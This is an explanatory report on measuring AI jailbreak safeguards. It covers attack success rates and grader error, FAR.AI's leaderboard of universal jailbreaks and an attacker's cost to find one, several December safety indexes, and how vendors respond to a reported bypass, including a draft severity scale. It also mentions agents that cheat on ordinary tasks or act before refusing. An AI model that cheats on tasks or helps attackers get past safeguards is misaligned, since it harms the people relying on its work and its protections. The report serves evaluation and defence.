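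Universality is the share of prohibited requests that one technique gets the product to answer. Tern's specification sets the threshold at 45 of 60 requests, so a technique that works on 30 doesn't count as a universal jailbreak, though it may be enough for an attacker who needs only one working exploit. A product with dozens of narrower bypasses can therefore still have "no universal jailbreak", and a study with a 50% threshold would describe the same product differently.

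Evaluators usually measure effort in testers' hours, which depend heavily on who the testers are. Cost in dollars depends on the attacker's tools and on what the vendor charges, so it is less objective than it looks. If Tern's vendor halved its prices, an automated attack would cost half as much even though the safeguards hadn't changed.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. It means little without the attack success rate, because a product with no safeguards scores a perfect 0%.

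### What counts as a successful answer

Testers have to decide which answers helped the attacker before they can calculate a success rate. An answer should count only if it is relevant, complete and usable. If an attacker asks for ransomware, a history of ransomware isn't relevant, a program with its main function missing isn't complete, and a program that doesn't run isn't usable.

Researchers often don't develop their own definition of harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the decision to whatever automated grader they used.

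Wan and colleagues then ran eight automated graders from those papers on the same set of answers. One grader searched for refusal phrases, three were classifiers, and four were prompts for a language model acting as judge. The answers came from two older open-weight models, which the researchers had attacked with the same 520 harmful requests. One of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and counted 48 successful attacks (4.6%).

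The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the model. All eight graders rejected 918 of the answers and accepted 10. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that humans had labeled as successful attacks.

The choice of grader changed which model looked safer. According to the human labels, the older and newer models were about equally vulnerable, at 4.2% and 5.0%. One classifier put them at 4.4% and 1.9%, and it had missed many of the newer model's fake news stories and fake reviews. A second classifier put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, and it had marked refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs. Only the second classifier's gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

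The success rate also depends on the cutoff. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

These success rates were low, so a few disputed answers make a large proportional difference. When Wan and colleagues compared this attack with a much stronger one, every grader scored the stronger one 58 to 91 percentage points higher. A buyer can probably trust a very large difference between two products whichever grader is used, but not a difference of three or four points. The human labels used as a reference are also one person's judgement and may be wrong.

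An answer can also look helpful but be wrong. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) built a grader that splits an answer into steps. It checks each step against web searches, checks that the steps are in a workable order, and then scores how far someone could get by following them. They applied it to multi-step answers labelled as successful jailbreaks in four public datasets.

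| Dataset | Earlier successes checked | Rejected by the new grader |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0 (0%) |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 15 (22.1%) |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 17 (34.7%) |
| JBB | 51 | 26 (51.0%) |

Across the four datasets, the grader rejected 58 of 245 answers (about 24%). Nobody independently confirmed whether the grader or the old labels were right, so these rejections show only that the two disagreed. When Wu and colleagues tested the new grader on 154 deliberately false answers that models had given instead of refusing, it wrongly accepted 42.2% of them, while five other methods accepted between 57.1% and 95.5%. On 262 answers with human labels, it did no better than the best simpler grader. It can also pass instructions that are too vague to follow, and it costs about $200 per thousand answers.

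The two papers disagree about how to score a model that answers a hacking request with steps that wouldn't work, which happens constantly in cyber tests. Wan and colleagues count the attack as a success because the model did what it should have refused to do, while Wu and colleagues count it as a failure because the attacker gained nothing usable. Both approaches are reasonable, since the first measures whether the safeguards enforced the policy and the second measures whether the attacker gained any new capability.

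Instead of choosing one measure, a tester can report two rates, one for answers that break the policy and one for answers that a specialist finds usable. If Tern gives prohibited answers to 20 of 60 requests and only 4 of those answers are usable, its filters are weak and the model is currently bad at the work. The model's lack of skill is poor protection, because the next version may be better.

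Scores should also reflect what the user asked for. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, recommend scoring the request and the response separately. A harmful answer to a plainly criminal request is then more serious than a slightly overgenerous answer to an ambiguous one, and refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. They advise testers to agree beforehand on what counts as a violation and to have cyber experts judge what an agent builds.

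When a model works as an agent, the grader has to examine its actions as well as its words. In December 2026 the evaluation company Arena published a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models working as agents. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, in 29.5% of cases the model refused only after taking an action. A grader that read only the final message would have recorded those cases as safe.

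### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives enough detail for outsiders to check how the scoring works. It compares four companies' leading models as of mid-July: Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

The researchers used 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, whatever reason the user gives. A language model wrote these, and outside specialists reviewed them. The other half are less technical and make the harmful intent obvious.

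The attacks were combinations of widely available techniques. Software assembled 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500. Because running all 1,500 attacks on every goal would have cost too much, the team tested them in three stages. It first tried each attack on 8 goals in a domain and kept those that succeeded on at least half. It then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new goals under the same rule, and tested those that passed on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 goals (75%) in at least one domain.

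This shortcut discards few effective attacks. An attack that really works on 75% of goals has about a 3% chance of failing the first stage through bad luck.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,200 |
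| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker products. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. But the expert mostly succeeded in the same domains as the random search (the correlation was 0.93), so cheap random attacks were a good guide to where a skilled person would get through.

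The models scored almost the same when Timm and colleagues sent the goals in plain words. They tried each goal ten times and counted it as answered if any attempt succeeded. Of the 72 cyber goals, Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol answered one and Grok 4.5 answered three. A buyer who ran only this baseline would have thought Gemini was as secure as Fable. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, recommends pairing a baseline test with an attack to measure how much the protection weakens.

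The baseline may also help explain why the products differed under attack. Fable 5's service blocked every plain request before the model produced anything, and GPT-5.6 Sol's blocked most of the cyber ones. Google's and SpaceXAI's services blocked no cyber requests at that stage, so a jailbreak had to get past only the later safeguards, including the models' own refusals.

A filter that blocks every harmful request could be very accurate, or it could be blocking almost every request on the subject. The leaderboard can't distinguish the two cases because it includes no harmless requests. Fable 5 was drawing complaints about false positives that summer, so its first place doesn't mean that it suits a security team.

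The test covered only chat, and the models had no tools. Each attack was fixed in advance and consisted of a message with at most a few scripted follow-ups. Real attackers change their approach after a refusal. Automated methods can do this too, but Timm and colleagues left them out because of their cost. A perfect score on this test therefore doesn't contradict AISI's partial bypass of Fable 5's launch safeguards in June, though Anthropic had also added a classifier between the two tests.

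### How good the grader was

Nobody could read several hundred thousand answers, so a language model graded them. It gave each answer three scores between 0 and 1. The answer had to score at least 0.75 for both complying with the request and relevance, and contain at least half of the harmful details on a list prepared for that goal.

Members of FAR.AI's red team, who were not specialists in chemistry or the other subjects, checked 600 of the grader's decisions. They accepted an answer if it was specific enough for a specialist to assess, but didn't verify that it was correct. The test by Wu and colleagues suggests that some answers of this kind would fail in practice. Timm and colleagues respond that jailbreaking used to make models' answers worse, but that, according to recent research, this effect is disappearing in more capable models.

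The grader agreed with the human labels in 89.0% of cases. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes (false positives) and missed 23.6% of real successes (false negatives). Here, "false positive" means a scoring error, not a harmless request that a safeguard blocks.

The overall agreement is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on which answers people checked. Of the 600 answers, 200 came from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, where the attacks almost never succeeded. The grader was right on 99% of those, but a grader that marked every attack as a failure would have been right on 100%. On the 400 answers from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where successful attacks were common, agreement was 84%.

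The team also had reviewers reread the 84 cases where the grader disagreed with the original human label. The reviewers saw neither verdict, and 18 labels were changed. This was sensible, but because the review left out cases where the grader and the label already agreed, it could only raise the agreement rate, which was 86% on the first pass.

A tester who knows the grader's error rates can estimate the true success rate by subtracting the share of failures wrongly counted as successes from the measured rate, then dividing the result by one minus the sum of the two error rates. With FAR.AI's overall figures, a measured rate of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.023) ÷ (1 − 0.023 − 0.236), or about 51%. A measured rate of 2% gives a negative result, so the grader's mistakes alone could explain it. The same grader can therefore understate the weakness of a bad product and overstate that of a good one.

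In cyber, the grader did better than average. It missed 5 of 44 successes (11.4%) and counted none of the 92 failures as successes. In biology it missed a third of successes. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology goal would probably score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The leaderboard found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, and the grader may be part of the reason. Attacks could still reach the threshold, as the expert's did against the older Grok 4.3, producing ten universal biology jailbreaks.

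The checks are less informative about the two strongest products, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. People did not label answers from either model, and the final labels for their predecessors contained no successes, so the grader's miss rate on such models is unknown. MLCommons adds that a grader with good overall accuracy can still have a blind spot for one family of attacks. FAR.AI broke down its error rates by domain and by model but not by type of attack, so a vendor using a similar grader should add that breakdown.

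### What a jailbreak costs

The simplest estimate of the cost of a successful attack is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If trying one attack costs $2 and one in 50 works, an attacker should expect to spend $100. FAR.AI calculates its headline averages in the same way, dividing the total spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5, the published figures imply about $3.65 per attack, which gives $58 when divided by the 6.3% success rate.

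In cyber alone, Grok's average was $24. The overall figure is higher because it includes spending in all five domains but counts a technique only once, even if it worked in several.

The technical report doesn't support FAR.AI's claim, in its announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. The $58 is the cost of developing a technique that is universal in at least one domain. Techniques found at random tended to work in only one domain, and none was universal in biology.

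A simple average also isn't what a single attacker would pay. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues estimate the cost to someone who wants one reliable jailbreak and then stops. They make several changes:

- **Confirmation.** The attacker has to check that a technique is reliable. The estimate allows 103 requests for this, enough to keep the chance of accepting a technique with a true success rate of 75% to about 5%, while giving an 80% chance of recognising one that works 85% of the time.
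- **Screening.** A sensible attacker tries each technique on 8 requests first and drops it if it fails on more than half.
- **Near-duplicates.** Ten versions of one idea are harder to stumble on than ten unrelated ideas, so the estimate rises when the successful attacks share many components.
- **Borderline techniques.** Those with success rates only a little above 50% get less weight, because they would probably fail confirmation.

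The cost is then the product of the price per request, the average number of requests per attack, the number of attacks tried per success, and a factor for duplication. If a share *s* of attacks passes the screen, the average number of requests per attack is 8 + 95*s*.

In an invented example, each request costs 5 cents, 5% of attacks pass the screen, and 2% pass both the screen and confirmation. The attacker sends an average of 12.75 requests per attack, which costs about 64 cents, so trying 50 attacks costs $32. A duplication factor of three raises this to $96. With the same duplication factor, an attacker who skipped the screen and sent all 103 requests every time would spend about $770.

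By this method, a universal cyber jailbreak costs $206 for Grok 4.5 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without screening, the figures are $954 and about $6,200. The same experiment therefore gives a cost of $24, $206 or $954 for a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5, depending on the assumptions.

The ranking depends much less on the assumptions than the dollar estimates do. Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions one at a time, and at every setting Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they include the cost of model usage but not of anyone's working time. They are useful for comparing products, but a hospital shouldn't treat $206 as the budget of the criminals who might attack it.

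### What zero successes can show

None of the 1,000 random attacks on Fable 5 was universal, but the true rate among such attacks could still be above zero. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a common method for proportions, and with no successes its upper limit at 95% confidence is 3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84), where *n* is the number of attempts. For 1,000 attempts, that is 0.38%.

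A quicker rule divides three by the number of attempts, which gives 0.30%. This figure is lower because the rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while the Wilson interval splits it between both sides.

| Result | 95% Wilson upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 6.0% |
| 0 of 500 | 0.76% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0.38% |

A limit of 0.38% still allows for many successful attacks, and an attacker needs only one. FAR.AI's components can form more than 100 million different attacks, and 0.38% of 100 million is 380,000.

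The limit applies only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. It is not an estimate of how often a specialist, a program that adapts to refusals, or next year's techniques would succeed. Adding the 500 expert attacks to the 1,000 random ones would not give a valid, tighter limit, because they come from different sources.

The estimate of more than $14,200 for the two strongest models comes from the same reasoning. Timm and colleagues replaced the zero in the cost formula with three successes, the most that the quick rule allows, and calculated the expected cost. They describe the result as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. But an expected cost is an average, so a lucky attacker could spend far less. If 0.3% of attacks work, someone who tries 100 has about a 26% chance of at least one success.

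The $14,200 bound is also odd because it is the same for all four models wherever no jailbreak turned up, whether or not the attacker screens first, even though screening cut Grok's cyber cost by more than three quarters. By the published formula, an attacker who screened out nearly everything would send about 8 requests per attack instead of 103. The bound for that attacker might be closer to $1,100, which is still well above the $206 and $581 for the weaker products.

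FAR.AI compares this bound with the simple average of $58 when it claims that costs varied by more than a hundredfold. For an attacker who doesn't screen, the cyber costs are $954 for Grok 4.5 and at least $14,200 for the strongest two, which is at least 15 times as much. This gap is smaller, but still very large for products that a customer might consider equivalent.

### Why repeated attempts count for less

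These intervals assume that every attempt is independent. In practice, attempts often come in related groups, called clusters. Suppose a tester tries 20 techniques on 50 requests each and none of the 1,000 attempts succeeds. The Wilson limit for 0 of 1,000 is 0.38%. But if each technique tends to work on either most requests or none, the result is closer to 0 of 20, for which the limit is 16%.

FAR.AI's attacks are also clustered, because each starts from one of 23 basic strategies. In the worst case, where attacks that share a strategy always succeed or fail together, the upper limit would be 14% instead of 0.38%. The true limit is somewhere between the two, since the attacks differ in their other components.

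Arena's ranking shows how strongly results can cluster. Arena ran 735 dangerous requests from real conversations five times each on every model, in a sandbox without internet access. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, but 凤凰网 reports that they complied with 28.8% of the requests at least once in five tries.

MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied most often, in 44.2% of runs. If its runs had been independent, it would have complied at least once with about 95% of the requests. The actual figure was 68.3%, so the model tended to treat a given request the same way each time. Under a standard model of clustered data, the 44.2% and 68.3% rates imply a correlation of about 0.5 between runs of the same request.

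The effective number of attempts is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of repeats and *r* is the correlation. For MiniMax, 3,675 runs are equivalent to about 1,200 independent ones, which increases the margin of error from about 1.6 percentage points to 2.8. It is simpler to calculate one score for each request and base the margin of error on the number of requests.

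Repeated tests are still worth running because attackers can retry too. A tester should report how often the product fails on a single try and how often it fails at least once in five tries. Arena's average failure rate nearly doubles from the first measure to the second.

Clustering also affects tests of agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a Gray Swan benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios and repeating each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time. Because that score is an average over the 25 scenarios, the model could have cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the others. A customer whose work resembled that one scenario would see far more cheating than the average.

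### The December indexes

Gray Swan's tracker and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index both launched on 1 December 2026. They are more current than FAR.AI's July results, which predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2, but they measure different things.

Gray Swan publishes results from 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. It keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a single jailbreak attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%.

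The tracker's four catastrophic risk areas are chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so cyber misuse is not among them. The tracker does have a general Security area and a benchmark for prompt injection, but that benchmark tests whether a model resists hidden instructions, not whether it refuses to help a criminal. A buyer can't assume that a model with a low (good) biology score is equally strong in cyber. None of the tracker's nine risk areas covers wrongful refusals, so a cautious product can score well without being marked down for refusing legitimate requests.

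The Safety Index at least partly addresses both gaps. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes its five component tests, including CyberSecEval-AA for offensive cyber requests and OR-Bench-AA for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The overall score averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the former.

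Another component is a version of FORTRESS, a set of 1,010 harmful prompts. Scale Labs gave each prompt a harmless counterpart, so testers can see whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones or just reacts to the subject. This design also suits cyber tests, though FORTRESS covers weapons, political violence and crime, with no separate cyber domain.

Combining the two rates into one score hides differences that matter to defenders. If refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, a product that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones scores about 89, and so does one that refuses 90% and answers 86%. A security team might find the first product unusable, and a public chatbot operator might find the second unsafe, so both should check the separate rates.

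The Safety Index deliberately starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. That makes grading easier, but it excludes the dual-use requests that cause most of the difficulty in security work. A model could do very well on the index and still refuse to check whether a patch works. The index also tests commercial models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without added classifiers. This is a realistic test of what an attacker could use, but it understates the protection at a hospital whose supplier adds filters to an open-weight model.

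| Public comparison | Does it measure cyber misuse? | Does it measure over-refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's leaderboard, July | Yes, in chat with fixed attacks | No |
| Gray Swan's tracker, December | Not as a separate misuse area | Not as a separate area |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index, December | Yes, for clearly harmful requests | Yes |
| Arena's agent ranking, December | Yes, for open-weight models only | No |

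Artificial Analysis also publishes a Cyber Index with a confusingly similar name. That index, launched in September, tests how capable agents are at finding and fixing vulnerabilities (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A safeguard failure could be more dangerous in an agent that scores high on it. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) criticize cyber benchmarks in general for concentrating on how well agents attack and neglecting when they should refuse. Their framework tests refusals in ordinary and adversarial conditions.

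Scale AI's November figures are a useful supplement on cyber misuse. In a test with 1,849 prompts, Oathout and colleagues recorded violations in 44% of cases for the strongest open-weight model, under 16% for every closed frontier model, and under 1% for the best two. These differences are large enough that they would hold with a different grader, so they are a reasonable basis for a shortlist. To choose between the best two, a hospital would need its own harmless tasks and a tester who adapts to refusals.

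## Responding when a bypass is reported

A product that scores well in tests can still fail after launch. FAR.AI tried 1,500 fixed attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, reports one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's practitioner article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Vendors therefore need a plan for responding to jailbreak reports, and buyers should ask to see it.

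### From report to repair

Suppose a researcher finds that Tern, the invented hospital assistant, will write exploits it should refuse. To receive the report, the vendor needs a published address that reaches its safeguards team and someone on duty when the message arrives. Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to monitor its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports.

The vendor then tries to reproduce the bypass from a new account on the launch configuration and records how often it works. If it never works, staff should ask the researcher for the date, the account type and the model that answered before closing the report, because a filter may have changed since the researcher's test.

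Next, to find out what the bypass gives an attacker beyond existing tools, staff can give the same task to an ordinary vulnerability scanner and to other widely available models. They should also try the technique on harder tasks than the researcher did. The demonstration may understate what the technique can do, because a researcher who has proved the point with an easy flaw has little reason to go on.

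The vendor rates the severity of the bypass to determine how fast it must act and whom to alert. It usually contains the problem before repairing it properly, for example by making a classifier stricter, switching off a feature, restricting suspicious accounts or withdrawing the model. These measures are crude, and a hospital that loses its assistant during a network break-in could suffer more from the withdrawal than from the bypass. The vendor should decide in advance which severity level justifies each measure and who can order it. It should also search its logs, if it kept them, for earlier uses of the technique.

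After the repair, testers repeat the old attack, try new ones and rerun the harmless requests. Then the vendor has to tell the people affected. The Frontier Model Forum warns against confusing information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which serve different purposes. In Tern's case, other developers might need the bypass technique so they can check their own products. A regulator might need an account of the harm, while the hospitals need to know whether to change their settings that day. A single message would give some of them too much detail and others too little.

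### The suspension of Fable 5

The best-known case followed these steps in a different order, starting with containment, which the government required. Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times before the release and heard no objection.

Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

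At about 5.30 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a letter placing both models under export controls, which limit who may receive a technology. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) described the order as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

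On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July to users of Anthropic's own services. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those platforms. Bove (2026) called the settlement "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

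Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days, and its users had at most a few hours' warning. A security team that depends on one model should already have chosen a backup it could switch to the next morning and tried its routine work on it.

### The two accounts

Officials thought the bypass gave access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as comparable threats, because none had reached Mythos's level. Any model at that level would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could prepare its defences.

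Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. One said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

An Anthropic source gave a different account of the day, saying the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. Both accounts could be true if the morning's conversations were vague, but they differ on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to act.

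Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor because less capable models could also find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report and write its one demonstration exploit. It said the behaviour was routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked only because of its wide safety margin.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, agreed after reading the Amazon report. She told Axios that the order was out of proportion to what the researchers had found, and that defenders need AI models to do this kind of work. She has long experience of vulnerability disclosure and built Microsoft's first bug bounty program, but she received the report from Anthropic. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, declined to discuss its conversations with officials.

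Much of the dispute rests on the word of one side.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The dates of launch, suspension and return | Anthropic's dated announcements, consistent with press reports |
| The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities and write one demonstration exploit | Anthropic, with partial support from Moussouris, who read the report |
| The bypass was a threat to national security | Unnamed officials, who gave no public evidence |
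| Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model | One unnamed official |
| Anthropic got 90 minutes' notice and no details | One unnamed Anthropic source |
| Less capable models could do the same work | Anthropic; others could check if they had the same test cases |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic |
| The new classifier blocks more harmless requests | Anthropic, which had no reason to invent this |

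Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the published findings were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique, because it covers only the flaws that the Amazon researchers found. Officials may have worried about what others could find with the same technique. That worry was reasonable, since AISI's red-teamers needed only about two days to extend their own bypass of Fable 5 from single questions to some agent tasks. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but the most useful evidence would be a trial of the technique on flaws that other models can't find, which neither side has published.

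On the available evidence, the government had a fair complaint if Anthropic dismissed the report for a whole morning. It had a much weaker case for cutting off every user, including defenders, over findings that Claude Haiku 4.5 could partly reproduce.

### What the repair achieved

Anthropic trained the new classifier with the government's help. Anthropic says that in the fraction of a percent of cases the classifier doesn't block, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Whether those answers are useful matters because attackers can retry, and even a 1% success rate would give a persistent attacker a good chance of getting one.

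Anthropic didn't say how many attempts the 99% figure was based on. A tester who saw no failures would need about 300 attempts to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%. Resilient Cyber says CAISI verified the figure, but Anthropic reported only CAISI's general praise for the safeguards. Fable 5 passed FAR.AI's test in July, after the repair, but that test didn't include the Amazon technique.

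If Anthropic was right that the technique gave access only to harmless work, the extra blocks on routine coding made the product worse for defenders and did little to stop attackers. The repair's main benefit was probably political, since it helped bring the model back. In September, Fable 5.1 kept exploit writing blocked but let everyone search source code, which was part of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to do in June.

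### The draft severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no shared way to say how serious the bypass was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Mitchell (2026) reported the draft's publication on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rater scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

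| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
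| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

A score of zero for capability gain ends the process, and the finding is rated CJS-0 no matter how broad or well known the technique is. Based on Anthropic's account, the Amazon report would probably be rated CJS-0.

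Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both concern skill. Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, so output scores lower if only an expert could tell the good parts from the bad. Ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A technique could be very hard to use and still give an expert hacker something new.

The total gives a provisional level, which the rater may raise but never lower. Anthropic suggests three reasons to raise it: a single output is dangerous enough to require a response, a fix is unlikely soon, or the jailbreak is much worse when combined with other unfixed ones.

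The first of these corrects a weakness of adding the scores. Suppose every axis ran from 0 to 4. A secret technique that gets Tern to write one expert-level exploit, after great effort, might score 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else, a total of 4. A public technique that works immediately on many tasks but barely helps might score 1 for capability gain and 4 on each of the other axes, a total of 13. If the exploit was for software that runs a hospital's ventilators, the first finding would be the emergency. Under the draft, the rater has to use judgement to rank it higher.

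In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the date affects the severity level. The jailbroken model does the same thing in all three entries, but the two set in December 2021 receive a more serious rating than the present-day one, which is CJS-0.

A rating can also rise over time. A technique that only one trusted researcher knows about in March may be on social media in April, which takes its discoverability score from zero to the maximum. The vendor should therefore date each rating and reassess it when the technique leaks or a stronger public model appears. An awkward side effect of this scoring is that a bypass looks less severe for as long as the researcher stays silent.

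Anthropic has promised to start preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. A buyer would also want deadlines for the less severe classes. Tern's contract might require the vendor to contain a critical bypass within four hours and a high-severity one within two days, and to tell the hospitals about both.

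### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The scale has since moved from Anthropic and its partners to the industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Forum had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. The system resembles CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three axes of the July draft.

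A vendor that quotes a severity level should now name the version it used. Before comparing a new rating with one made under the draft, a buyer should check the Forum's own document to see how discoverability affects the rating and whether the calculated level is still a minimum.

The Forum gives the system wider backing than the draft had. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed six member firms in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole also described the Forum as industry-supported, so the companies whose products need rating still fund the organisation that writes the rules.

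### Who sets the baseline

Capability gain is the axis that can end the calculation, and it depends on what the rater counts as an existing tool. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes fixed baselines from moving ones, warns of "risk creep" and calls the choice between the two baselines an open question.

A moving baseline, like the one in Anthropic's draft, compares each jailbreak with the tools available at the time, which avoids treating a harmless finding as an emergency. But if each new model is 10% better at finding flaws than the last, every release looks like a small step, even though the models are more than twice as good after eight releases. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026, would show the whole increase, but raters using it would keep giving high ratings to things that every free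 model could do. Raters can use the moving baseline to decide how urgently to respond to a report, and publish ratings against the fixed one each year to show how much the general danger has grown.

Vendors also help set the moving baseline when they release products. Anthropic used Opus 4.8, among other models, to show that the Amazon report revealed nothing new. The comparison was fair because attackers could use Opus 4.8 too, but it means that a company's past releases can lower the severity assigned to its current failures.

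Jailbroken rival models are harder to account for when rating a bypass's severity. FAR.AI estimated that a reliable cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs an attacker about $206. If a rater counts jailbroken Grok as an existing tool, one company's weak safeguards lower the severity ratings of every other company's bypasses. If the rater ignores it, the rating overstates what the attacker gains. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes frontier AI as "only as safe as its weakest model", which supports counting it. A good report would give the rating both with and without jailbroken rivals.

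The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about which baseline to use. Anthropic compared the output with what other models could produce. The official who spoke of the bar set by Mythos was concerned with the capability behind the safeguards, which a slightly better bypass might have released. The draft CJS scale uses the same comparison as Anthropic. Governments will probably still care about the capability behind the safeguards, so an agreed rating may not prevent a similar dispute.

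### Whether a vendor can rate itself

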